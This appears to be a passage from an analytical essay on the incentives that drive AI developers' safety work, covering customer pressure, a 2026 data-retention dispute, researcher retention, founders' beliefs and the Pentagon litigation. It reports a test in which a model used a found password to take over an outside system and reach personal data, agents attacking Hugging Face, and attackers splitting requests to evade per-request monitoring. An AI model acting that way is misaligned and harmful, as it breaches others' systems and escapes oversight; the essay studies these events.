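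A developer has a commercial reason to protect its weights, because they are valuable property. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026), Anthropic delayed training a new model for more than a month while it strengthened its protection against theft. It warned investors that such delays could hold back revenue and leave it behind its competitors. Customer pressure poorly explains this precaution, since most customers would rather have had the new model sooner.

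Testing before release gives the prediction more support. Wan and colleagues gave four developers a point for publishing risk tests at release, and two of them, IBM and AI21 Labs, sell mainly to businesses. But Mistral also sells to businesses, and it received a failing grade from the Future of Life Institute. If Mistral's customers add their own controls, as the company argued, some businesses may take over part of the safety work instead of demanding it from the developer.

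Anthropic and OpenAI don't fit the theory neatly. Anthropic passed OpenAI in business customers only in April 2026, according to data from the payments company Ramp cited by Axios. So in 2025, OpenAI seems to have had more business customers than Anthropic but lower safety grades. The theory still holds if what matters is the share of a company's income that comes from businesses, because OpenAI also sold to many consumers. But the beliefs of Anthropic's founders could also explain its higher grades.

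The growth of business sales also complicates comparisons of effort over time. Anthropic's revenue rose from $1.16 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, The Indian Express reports. In the simple model of effort, C, the motive that comes from business customers, may have grown while T, the regulatory threat, shrank. If effort held steady, customers may have replaced regulators as the reason for it, at least for precautions that customers want.

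### The dispute over stored prompts

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and a related model, Claude Mythos 5, to approved partners. It announced that it would keep customers' prompts to these models, and the answers, for at least 30 days. Many businesses had relied on zero data retention, under which the developer discards each prompt and answer after processing them. Under the June policy, they could keep that arrangement only with Anthropic's older models.

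Anthropic wanted the records because an attacker can divide a job into pieces that look harmless. One account might ask how to list the computers on a network, another for a script that tests logins, and a third for a quick way to compress files. An IT department could have good reasons for any of these requests. Software that checks each request separately, without keeping a record, would probably allow all three, whereas stored records can reveal that they belong together. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* adds that thieves sometimes use the stolen login details of the company's business customers, which is hard to detect without monitoring traffic over time.

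So business customers got some of the protection, but much of the benefit went to people outside the contract, such as potential victims of cyberattacks. The businesses bore the inconvenience, since a business that lets another company hold its data may have to notify its own customers and change its contracts with them. Some businesses also hold material that only certain people are allowed to read, such as privileged legal documents or reports on drug safety.

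Within days of the release, Forrester, a market research firm that advises business buyers, published *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* (2026). It offered clients guidance on discussing the models with their boards.

In *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, Metz quotes an Anthropic report which predicted that the policy would be unpopular and "pose real risks to our business success (especially if competitors do not follow)." Customer demand therefore cannot explain why Anthropic adopted the policy, though it does help explain what happened next.

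OpenAI did not follow, and on 19 August it promised eligible customers that it would keep discarding their data, in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). In the same post, OpenAI acknowledged that some serious risks may become visible only across several interactions, and that its existing safeguards for these customers checked each interaction individually. It was testing a replacement, Private Safety Processing, with a few early customers. According to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), the new system would look for patterns across related interactions and send OpenAI only a narrowly defined warning.

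Two weeks later, Anthropic partly backed down. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) attributes the change to complaints from businesses that could not use the models with sensitive information. Anthropic promised a system called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, designed with more than 100 customers, including security chiefs from the largest US banks. Until it was ready, eligible customers could use Fable for their internal work with zero retention. Anthropic continued to check their requests as they arrived and reserved the right to withdraw the concession. But for these customers it temporarily gave up the stored records it had said it needed to catch the most sophisticated misuse.

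An early version of the new system began to reach customers on 23 November. As Metz describes it, customers still have to keep their data for 30 days, but they can keep it in their own cloud accounts and hold the encryption keys. Anthropic's software periodically scans it for signs of an attack. If the software finds something, the customer receives the details and decides what to do. Anthropic also gets an alert but cannot see the data behind it. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that the customer's own security team must now handle the alerts.

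The compromise is better for safety than plain zero retention and better for privacy than the June rule. Customers had a legitimate complaint, since a large store of confidential prompts is a target for thieves. The weakness is that the customer now decides how to respond. A bank that learns of a stolen password will want to act quickly, but a company whose own managers are misusing the model may not, and Anthropic can no longer read the records to find out. An attack spread across several customers could also be harder to piece together if each stores its own part of the evidence.

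The June rule's cost to Anthropic is harder to estimate. Mowshowitz notes that the registration statement discusses Fable's data retention issues on page 49, and he counts them among the reasons growth slowed in the third quarter of 2026. But he also mentions several unpopular Claude models and a strong rival from OpenAI, and revenue still grew by 45% in three months. According to Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*, Anthropic had said it would not apply the rule to its latest Opus model. Customers who disliked the rule could use Opus instead, so Anthropic may have lost some Fable sales but kept those customers.

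### When a customer's own agents misbehave

There is a good argument that business customers will push AI companies to keep investing in safety. An agent with access to a company's systems can do more damage than a chatbot if it misunderstands its instructions, for example by deleting records or sending money to the wrong account. As businesses hand over more work to agents, they need systems that stay within their instructions even when nobody is watching, which is also much of what alignment researchers want.

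The incidents Anthropic disclosed to investors illustrate the overlap. In one cybersecurity test, a mistake had left an early version of a model connected to the internet while it attempted an impossible task. The model kept trying, found a stored password and used it to take control of an outside organisation's system, where it also reached someone's personal data, according to Hindustan Times. The registration statement describes a model's unwanted entry into other people's systems as "misaligned behavior", CBS News reports, and a bank would consider it a security breach.

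Anthropic says some of its business customers now want help monitoring AI agents for signs of theft or sabotage, as businesses have long monitored employees. Anthropic has a commercial interest in saying this, but the claim is plausible because the agents work inside the customers' systems.

The overlap between what business customers want and what safety requires does not extend to deliberate misuse. An agent that reliably does what its user wants will do the same for a fraudster, who has no reason to complain. Preventing this kind of harm means refusing some requests, and honest customers complain when they are refused by mistake.

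Another gap is that customers can reward a developer for fixing everyday errors but have trouble rewarding it for preventing rare disasters, which almost none of them will ever see. Suppose each of 11,900 customers gives its agents 10,000 tasks a month, and one task in 10 million goes badly wrong. The developer would expect about 12 cases a month, but a single customer would expect one about every 83 years, so it would have no way to notice the danger when comparing suppliers.

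Businesses' purchases in 2025 and 2026 suggest that they cared more about everyday performance than about this kind of safety. Customers who had spent $100 with Anthropic a year earlier were spending about $900 by September 2026, according to The Indian Express. Two months before that, Anthropic had announced that its models had broken into real computer systems. Mowshowitz did not mention the break-ins among his reasons for the slower third quarter. In June, before the break-ins, the head of the start-up Mill told Axios that the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models was "existential".

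Businesses may have decided that a fault in a badly configured test posed little danger to them. They also had few safer suppliers to switch to, since OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, that same July. Customers can punish a supplier for unsafe conduct only if a rival offers a safer product that works about as well.

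## Attracting and keeping researchers

Business customers rarely see how an AI company tests its models or protects their weights, but many of its employees do, and the company cannot easily replace them. Few companies own enough computing power to train a frontier model, so few researchers have trained one. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in September 2026 and annual revenue of more than $6.6 million per employee. Some employees contribute far more than others, and losing one who knows why a training run keeps failing could delay a model.

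Researchers can use this bargaining power by resigning, or by staying and protesting, alone or in an open letter. They can also accept lower pay from a company whose aims they share, which makes it cheaper for that company to hire good people.

### Why belief in the work is worth money

*Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents* (Besley and Ghatak, 2005) studies workers who care about their organisation's purpose, which economists call its mission. The paper is mainly about organisations such as schools and charities, but its reasoning also applies to a company that promises to make AI safe.

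In a simplified version of their model, a worker chooses how much effort *e* to put into a project, and *e* is also the chance that the project succeeds. Success is worth π to the company, which pays the worker a bonus *b* if it happens. The worker also values success at θ for its own sake. If effort costs the worker *e*²/2, the worker's best choice is:

*e* = *b* + θ

The company keeps π − *b* when the project succeeds, so its most profitable bonus is:

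*b* = (π − θ)/2

Each extra dollar of belief therefore lets the company cut the bonus by 50 cents and still get more effort. The next table uses invented numbers, in which success is worth $800,000 to the company. (The formulas count in millions of dollars.)

| Worker | Bonus for success | Chance of success | Company's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does not care about the mission | $400,000 | 40% | $160,000 |
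| Values success at $400,000 | $200,000 | 60% | $360,000 |
| Has stopped believing, same bonus | $200,000 | 20% | $120,000 |

If the company breaks its safety promises and the worker stops believing in it, the company's expected gain drops from $360,000 to $120,000. The company can raise that to at most $160,000, by doubling the bonus. Precautions that preserve the worker's belief would therefore be worth up to $200,000 to the company. A rival can also hire a disillusioned worker more easily, because the job's value to the worker, beyond basic pay and after the cost of effort, has fallen from $180,000 to $20,000.

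Besley and Ghatak warned that an organisation whose staff believe in its mission may resist change. This could be an advantage for an AI developer, because it would make a safety commitment harder to drop. But some researchers care most about curing diseases or being the first to build a machine more capable than people, and their enthusiasm makes it harder for the company to delay.

### When employees can press for safety

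The need to attract and keep researchers can make models safer only if enough employees care about safety, can see what the company does, and have a better place to work. Any of these conditions can be missing. A researcher who trains models may not know how much time testers had to examine them. A researcher who does know may find that every other developer gives its testers just as little time, and that a university has too little computing power for the same research.

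Employees may also be unable to tell the public what they have seen. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published a letter, six of them anonymously. According to The Hill, they complained that broad confidentiality agreements let them raise concerns only with the companies that might be failing to address them. They wrote that without effective government oversight of these companies, employees were "among the few people who can hold them accountable to the public". Confidentiality agreements weaken protest more than they weaken resignation, because an employer notices when people leave even if they cannot say why.

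If companies invest in safety because they need researchers, we would expect them to make concessions after employees resign or write letters of protest. They should also protect the safety work that employees can see. The public cannot see much of this work, such as a safety team's share of computing power, so a company worried mainly about its image would have less reason to protect it. Developers whose employees joined because of safety should do more than those that recruit mainly with money. The federal retreat from regulation should not weaken this motive, and might strengthen it if employees feel that nobody else is monitoring the companies.

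### What happened at OpenAI

Employees used this power most dramatically in November 2023, after OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly in part over safety. Nearly all of the company's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft (Fortune, 2026). The board gave in, Altman returned, and the directors most concerned with safety lost their seats.

So researchers can force a developer to change course within days if they agree on a demand and have somewhere to go together. Here they used that power against the directors most worried about safety. The 770 people may still have cared about safety themselves. Many may have thought the board handled the firing badly, and they stood to lose a great deal of money if the company fell apart.

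Six months later, a much smaller group left because of safety. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the Superalignment team, resigned in May 2024. Their team worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people, and OpenAI had given the team only a fraction of the computing power it had promised. Leike said publicly that safety had lost out to new products. He went on to lead alignment research at Anthropic, as Observer's *11 Executives Driving Anthropic’s Meteoric Rise in the A.I. Boom* (2025) notes.

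OpenAI disbanded the team even though its members cared about safety, could see that they were short of computing power and could go to another employer. This counts against the prediction that companies protect the safety work their employees can see. A company can easily lose a small team if the researchers who build its products stay.

Resignations can reduce the pressure on a company to invest in safety. The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that the people who care most about an organisation's quality are often the first to leave, which removes those who would have complained loudest. Suppose two developers each have 20 researchers who would press for more testing, and management gives way once 20 people press. If 15 of them move from one company to the other, the company they left can ignore the five who remain. Their new employer had already given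 way, so total safety effort falls.

If a company does more safety work only once 30 of its people press for it, neither company would have done so before the move. Afterwards the second has 35 people pressing, so total safety effort rises. Resignations are most useful when they bring together people who were too scattered to have influence. Anthropic is arguably the best example, since its seven founders left OpenAI over disagreements about safety and built a company that other worried researchers could join.

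### Pay and mission in 2025

In the summer of 2025, Meta set up a laboratory to build superintelligence and recruited researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other rivals, reportedly offering some of them packages worth more than $100 million. Meta's poor safety grades evidently did not deter the recruits, who included the OpenAI researcher Shengjia Zhao.

Meta's high pay for researchers fits Besley and Ghatak's model, in which an employer must pay more when workers are less attached to its mission. But Meta was also trying to catch up quickly, and a company in a hurry would have paid a lot regardless of its reputation for safety.

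The venture capital firm SignalFire published the best-known figures on retention in May 2025. It reported that about 80% of Anthropic's recruits were still there after two years, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. It also found that engineers at OpenAI were about eight times more likely to leave for Anthropic than engineers at Anthropic were to leave for OpenAI. These numbers look like evidence that researchers prefer the more careful employer.

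SignalFire's data leave that conclusion uncertain. The firm draws heavily on public career profiles, which show where people work but not why they moved. The figures cover employees in general, many of whom do no research. They were also published before Meta's recruitment drive, so they don't show whether Anthropic's employees were less likely to accept large offers. The gap between Anthropic and Google DeepMind is small, although their safety grades differed considerably.

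Staying at Anthropic was also very profitable. Observer reports that investors valued the company at $61.5 billion in March 2025, $183 billion in September and $350 billion in November. An employee's shares could have gained more than 400% in those eight months, before dilution from new shares. The retention data therefore can't be used to tell whether employees stayed for the mission or for the money.

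### How shares change what employees want

Most researchers at these companies receive part of their pay in shares. In 2025, Anthropic offered to buy back up to 20% of the shares of anyone who had worked there for at least two years, capped at $2 million per person, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. Such a requirement rewards employees for staying two years, the same period over which SignalFire measured retention, but they may not have expected the offer when they joined.

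Someone who sold the full $2 million kept shares worth at least $8 million. At Anthropic's market value of roughly $2 trillion in November 2026, those shares would have been worth about $260 million, or less after dilution. If a safety delay then lowered the share price by 1%, this person would lose up to $2.6 million. Even people who believe in the mission may hesitate to press for a delay that could cost them that much.

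Shares that an employee would forfeit by leaving discourage resignation, but money from shares already sold can make it easier to leave. A researcher who has sold a few million dollars' worth does not need the salary, and can afford to resign or work for a charity.

### A letter that the executives signed too

In "Pacing the Frontier", a statement published on 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI developers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down*. Such tools would make it possible to slow AI that increasingly develops itself.

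The statement had 1,134 signatories at launch. A copy of the list by akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, shows that 267 of them were anonymous. Fortune (2026) counted more than 1,200 the next day, and Willison later reported 1,324.

The open letter was an unusual protest because some of the employers joined in. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it with several of his co-founders, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Zhao, by then Meta's chief scientist, also signed, so accepting a job at Meta did not mean he was unconcerned about the pace of AI. OpenAI also issued a company statement, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, saying that the world might at some point need to pace AI development and that it hoped to contribute to government-led work on the tools.

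This support is weak evidence that companies give way to their employees. The letter asked the government to act and did not require any developer to delay a model or give a safety team more computing power. Executives could sign it without giving up much, and those who did may already have agreed with their employees. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training that summer, but the more obvious reason for the pauses is that their models had just broken into other organisations' systems.

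Nearly a quarter of the original signatories withheld their names. They may have wanted privacy, but some probably feared that signing would harm their careers, even though executives had also signed.

The letter also connects this motive with the threat of regulation. Insider.gr's *«Η AI θα σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους»* reports the letter's warning that competition makes it hard for any company to slow down alone. Researchers who accept this have a reason to lobby governments instead of their own managers, because if only one company made concessions, its rivals could continue. Employees can therefore help revive the threat of regulation after politicians have let it fade.

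Another letter put more direct pressure on employers. In it, hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees called for limits on military AI after Anthropic rejected an arrangement with the US Department of War that their own companies were reportedly negotiating to accept. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits on military AI* quotes the signatories as saying that officials were trying to divide the companies by making each fear that another would give in, and that this strategy "only works if none of us know where the others stand."

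A researcher who resigns over some work, or refuses it alone, may be replaced by someone more willing. If researchers at rival companies instead sign a letter refusing the same work, no company gains an advantage by taking it on. For frontier safety, such a letter would have to name a specific precaution and be signed by enough researchers whom the companies could not replace. "Pacing the Frontier" had more than enough signatures but did not demand a specific precaution.

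### Jacob Coxon's two departures

Jacob Coxon had spent three years on pretraining, in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text. In early September 2026 he resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the company and his former employer, OpenAI, were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", according to Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence*.

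He had left OpenAI for Anthropic earlier that year, partly because Anthropic had a better reputation for safety. That first move is what the theory predicts, since a researcher with scarce skills chose the more careful of two employers. It is better evidence than SignalFire's figures because he gave his reasons, and because he worked on making models more capable, so Anthropic's reputation had helped it recruit someone valuable to its products as well as its safety research.

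His second departure was from Anthropic, whose safety efforts he thought were sincere. Coxon had concluded that no company could responsibly build AI more capable than people without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown, according to Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, a Greek article based on the Wall Street Journal. More testing or a larger safety team at Anthropic would not have resolved his main objection, and neither would a move to another company.

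The same article calls him one of the first people to leave Anthropic over safety, though a safety researcher had left earlier in the year to study poetry and warned that the world was in danger. OpenAI had lost many more people over safety, which may mean that Anthropic's employees had less to object to. They also had fewer alternatives, since they already worked for the developer with the best safety grades.

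Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and that the company had no plan yet. According to Insider.gr, Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone in the next decade at more than 10% and said that Anthropic was doing its best but was not on track to solve alignment for superintelligence.

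Few companies have a senior employee who would say this in public. The remark suggests that Anthropic tolerates open criticism from its staff, and that people in important positions there care about safety and see the company's shortcomings. It does not show that they can change the company's pace. Mowshowitz reads the registration statement as showing that Anthropic is willing to let outside evaluators work inside the company but will slow down only if the whole industry does.

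### A vote for employees

Anthropic is also giving its employees a small formal role in running the company. It says in its registration statement that it will issue a special class of stock, Class E, to employees other than the co-founders. Class E shares carry no right to profits and let holders vote only on certain matters. Mowshowitz says each employee's votes are almost entirely proportional to the number of ordinary shares they have pledged to charity. Ten employees who pledge a million shares each would therefore have about as many votes as a thousand who pledge 10,000 each.

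This gives the most influence to people who own many shares and plan to give them away. Such people are more likely than most to care about the public, and they will personally gain less if the share price rises. However, those who have promised shares to a charity may still want the price to rise so that the charity can sell them for more.

Employees' votes matter most in relation to the separate trust that elects a majority of Anthropic's directors. According to Mowshowitz, the founders and employees can overrule the trust if they act together. If the founders need those votes, employees have bargaining power and could refuse to help weaken the trust. But they could also help the founders remove a restraint that the trust had imposed for safety. OpenAI's employees did something similar in 2023, without formal votes.

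Class E shares expire when the founders' special voting share does. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that this happens once the company that holds the founders' share has had fewer than three of the seven founders in it for 90 days. Employees would lose their vote after most of the founders who gave it to them had left that company.

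### When models do more of the research

This bargaining power depends on researchers being scarce, and developers are trying to reduce that scarcity. Mowshowitz describes Anthropic's core business plan as using AI to build better AI. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February.

The figure should be interpreted cautiously because Anthropic chose the definition of "leads", used its own models to make the ratings and counted work that people still supervise. The company was also about to sell shares, and the result would appeal to investors. The figure also doesn't mean that the company could do without 26% of its researchers, since the remaining work may be the hardest to automate.

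Suppose a developer needs all of its 100 researchers, and a model then takes over 26% of their work. If the total amount of work stays the same, 26 researchers can resign without delaying anything. But a developer racing its competitors will probably use the spare time for more research, so each resignation will still slow it down. Researchers who can direct many AI agents at once may even become more valuable, because so much work would stop without them.

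Automation could therefore concentrate bargaining power in a smaller group of researchers before it reduces their bargaining power overall. Whom the company kept would then matter a great deal. It could keep the people who cared most about safety or those least likely to object, and it would have far fewer people to persuade. With fewer people working on each model, fewer would also know if the company skipped a test.

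## What founders believe about the risk

If AI lets a developer employ fewer researchers, its safety decisions will depend even more on its leaders. Several leaders of AI companies have warned for years that the technology could be catastrophic. In May 2023, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Amodei puts the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026).

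Founders who believe AI could kill everyone have a reason to be cautious even if no regulator or customer asks them to be, since they would die too. But many people doubt that founders who say they fear AI mean it, because those founders are building it.

### Statements and costly signals

A company gives up little by saying that AI is dangerous. The warning can even help sales, because a dangerous product sounds like a powerful one. In March 2023, Elon Musk signed an open letter asking developers to pause training of the most powerful models for at least six months. That July he announced his own AI company, xAI, which later received some of the industry's lowest safety grades.

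Expensive actions are better evidence of what founders believe than cheap ones. The economist Michael Spence explained in 1973 how a costly signal works, using education as his example. A degree can show employers that someone is capable, even if the courses taught nothing useful, as long as less capable people would find it too hard to earn. Similarly, a precaution shows that a founder is worried about AI only if an unworried founder would have found it too expensive.

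Let *c* be the cost of a precaution and *g* what the company gets back from it, such as sales, recruits and avoided lawsuits. Let *b* be the amount a worried founder would pay purely to reduce the danger. An unworried founder takes the precaution if *g* is greater than *c*, and a worried one takes it if *g* + *b* is greater than *c*. The precaution therefore reveals something about the founder only if:

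*g* < *c* < *g* + *b*

Suppose a delay costs $300 million. If the company gets $50 million back in good publicity, only a founder who would pay more than $250 million for safety will choose the delay. If the publicity is worth $400 million, every founder will choose the delay, so an observer learns nothing about what any of them believes. Outsiders can sometimes estimate the cost of a delay, *c*, but rarely the company's gain from it, *g*.

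Opponents can also use a company's own warnings against it. In November 2026, a think tank aligned with President Trump cited Anthropic's warnings about frontier AI when it backed the Pentagon against the company in court, as Foretek (2026) reports in *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*.

### Why someone who fears AI might build it

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that he joined the field in 2014 because he thought AI could speed up medical research. By 2016 he was also working on AI's risks, and wondered whether he should be in the field at all. He decided that the chance of disaster depends heavily on how people build and govern AI.

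That belief can justify joining a race. Suppose a careful company is deciding whether to stop. If it stops, there is a chance *q* that its rivals build the dangerous system anyway, and a chance *r* of catastrophe if they do. If the company continues, the overall chance of catastrophe is *m*. A founder who cares only about avoiding the catastrophe should continue if:

*m* < *q* × *r*

The next table uses invented numbers.

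| Situation | *q* | *r* | Risk if the company stops | Risk if it continues | Safer choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals will almost certainly build the system | 95% | 20% | 19% | 15% | Continue |
| Rivals may give up too | 50% | 20% | 10% | 15% | Stop |
| The company's presence makes everyone hurry | 95% | 20% | 19% | 22% | Stop |

In the first case, the founder continues despite expecting a 15% chance of catastrophe. Stopping would remove a careful company from the race and leave the danger almost unchanged, or slightly greater. The company can develop safety methods that its rivals copy if it continues, and it has more influence when governments write rules. So building AI doesn't prove that a founder is insincere about the risk.

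The argument depends on numbers that nobody can measure, and founders who stand to become very rich have an obvious reason to choose numbers that favour continuing. It also leaves out the value of delay. If one company's departure slowed the race by a year, everyone would have another year for safety research, even if a rival eventually built the same system. And if every company believes it is more careful than the others, they can all use this argument to keep racing.

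Amodei calls his answer a "race to the top", in which a careful company pressures its rivals to match it. When someone joins Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies then nearly always become much more interested in the practice. If so, a sincere founder can use the competition for researchers to make other companies safer.

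Amodei admits that this works best for the leading company, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety. He considers even the best current safety practice badly inadequate, so he doesn't think the safety gains justify encouraging the race.

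Amodei calls a complete halt infeasible and undesirable. He doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, he expects great benefits from it, and he believes companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei does not explain why he thinks Anthropic would notice in time.

### When one company's caution depends on another's

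A founder who fears both AI and careless rivals will probably make some precautions depend on what rivals do. The next table compares how such a founder and one who cares only about profit would respond to a rival's decision.

| The rival's choice | Founder who fears the danger | Founder who cares only about profit |
|---|---|---|
| Slows down | Slows down | Races, to take the rival's customers |
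| Races | Races | Races |

The two founders behave differently only after a rival slows down. Until then, a promise to slow down if everyone else does is weak evidence, because the profit-seeking founder can make the same promise and expect never to have to keep it. Helping make an agreement possible, for example by letting outsiders check the company's work, is better evidence.

If founders' beliefs drive safety effort, we should expect companies to take some precautions that nobody sees and some that cost revenue. Founders should also support rules that bind their own companies, and their positions should not change much when the government does. Fear of rivals would limit what a company does alone, but it should make a founder more supportive of regulation, because a law that applies to every company removes the disadvantage of acting first.

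### What the founders asked of legislators

Altman told a Senate committee in May 2023 that government regulation of AI was crucial. He proposed a new agency that would license the most capable models and could revoke the licence of a company that broke its safety rules. In May 2025, after the federal retreat had begun, he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before a release would be disastrous for American leadership in AI. He wanted light federal rules instead of a different set in each state.

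The regulatory-threat explanation fits this change well. In 2023, new rules seemed likely, so a company had reason to help write them, but by 2025 it could hope to avoid them. Altman may also have changed his mind for other reasons, such as stronger competition from China. And his 2023 proposal for a licensing system might have helped OpenAI commercially by keeping out smaller competitors.

Anthropic's position changed less. In 2025, Republicans in Congress tried to impose a ten-year moratorium on states enforcing their own AI laws, without passing federal rules to replace them. Amodei publicly opposed the moratorium, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it that July. Anthropic also endorsed SB 53, California's law on frontier AI. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a Tech Trenches blog post highly critical of the company, acknowledges this endorsement.

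Anthropic could support SB 53 without changing much. The law requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Anthropic already published a framework, so it had less to change than a developer with weaker practices would have had. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic then wrote a separate document to comply with the law and kept its own policy alongside it.

California's earlier bill, SB 1047, was stricter. In 2024, Anthropic asked legislators to soften it, then said that the benefits of the amended version probably outweighed its drawbacks. OpenAI opposed the bill, and the governor vetoed it. Musk supported it, although it would have applied to xAI. xAI still got poor grades for safety, so support for binding rules is not a reliable sign of safety effort.

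Anthropic's lobbying in October 2026 is harder to reconcile with its public position. Tech Trenches describes a leaked draft bill that the company had been promoting in Congress. The bill would have overridden state rules on disclosing risks, reporting incidents and using outside evaluators. It would have let only the Commerce Department ask a judge to halt a model, and only if the model posed an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people.

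After criticism, an Anthropic policy lead said the company would change the part about state laws. Amodei wrote in a November essay that federal law should mainly set a minimum and that companies should remain liable for careless harm even if they comply. Anthropic may have offered to override state laws to win votes in Congress, but a founder who had fought the 2025 moratorium would probably have been uncomfortable with that compromise.

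The same day, OpenAI published a statement signed by Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, saying it would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it. It asked other developers to promise the same. Tech Trenches points out that the statement had no numerical threshold, no timetable and no one to enforce it. Altman's renewed interest in limits came after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which could have changed his beliefs. It also came as pressure for regulation was growing again in Washington.

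### The dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic risked more in February 2026, when it refused a demand from the US military. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, Anthropic had a $200 million Pentagon contract and was the first frontier developer to put its models on classified government networks. The Pentagon demanded permission to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic kept its ban on using it for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons.

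On 27 February, President Trump and Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, announced that they would remove Anthropic from the government's supply chain. Hegseth formally designated the company a supply-chain risk on 3 March. The Pentagon then ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and banned contractors from using them on Pentagon work. Because the government relied on two laws, Anthropic sued in two courts.

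Anthropic won in California on 27 August, when Judge Rita Lin set aside the designation under the narrower law, which covers sabotage or subversion by an adversary. She found that enforcing contract terms in good faith was not sabotage or subversion. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that she also considered the designation unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's public comments on AI policy. She wrote that the government wanted to "make a public example out of Anthropic for its 'arrogance'", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

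On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation 2–1. The law behind it covers the risk that anyone might "manipulate" a product, and the majority decided that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counted as manipulation. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could interfere with the military version after delivery, but the judges thought it was enough that the company trained the model and could in theory send updates. They also found that the Pentagon had acted because of the contract dispute, not Anthropic's public statements.

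Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She argued that the law was about hostile or deceptive conduct, and that the majority's reading would let the government blacklist any contractor whose honest restrictions it disliked.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona (2026), in *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). On 18 November, the government asked the court to deny the request, arguing that the case raised no legal question of broad importance (Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the court to grant a rehearing because in three major cases since 2018 it had reversed panels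 that sided with the executive.

Even if paid in a single year, the contract would have been worth about 4% of Anthropic's 2025 revenue of $4.6 billion. The designation put much more revenue at risk, since some contractors may drop Claude entirely to avoid mistakes. According to Nolan, Anthropic warned investors of "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends. The appeals court doubted that the harm was that serious, because Anthropic's reported value had since risen above $900 billion. But the founders did not know in February that the company's value would rise like this.

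The threat of regulation doesn't explain Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms well, because a company that mainly wanted good relations with the government would have accepted them. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the appeals court said it had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions". But the judges did not have to decide what the founders believed, because in their view the law depended on what Anthropic did, not why.

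The refusal may also have helped Anthropic keep its staff. Hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI called for similar limits, so Anthropic's researchers might have been angry if it had given in. The dispute was about how a government uses AI, rather than AI escaping human control. The refusal shows that Anthropic's founders will give up money and political favour for a principle, but it is weaker evidence that they would give up their place in the AI race.

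### Dropping the promise to pause

That same week, Anthropic weakened its most expensive safety promise. It had promised in its frontier safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The new policy relies more on published safety plans and on reports about the risks of Anthropic's models.

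We would expect this kind of condition from a founder who fears careless rivals. A company with a long lead can use some of it for safety and stay ahead, but a company that pauses without a lead may just let someone else decide how fast the field moves. A company that cared only about profit would also want to drop the promise, though, so we cannot tell from the change what Anthropic's founders believed.

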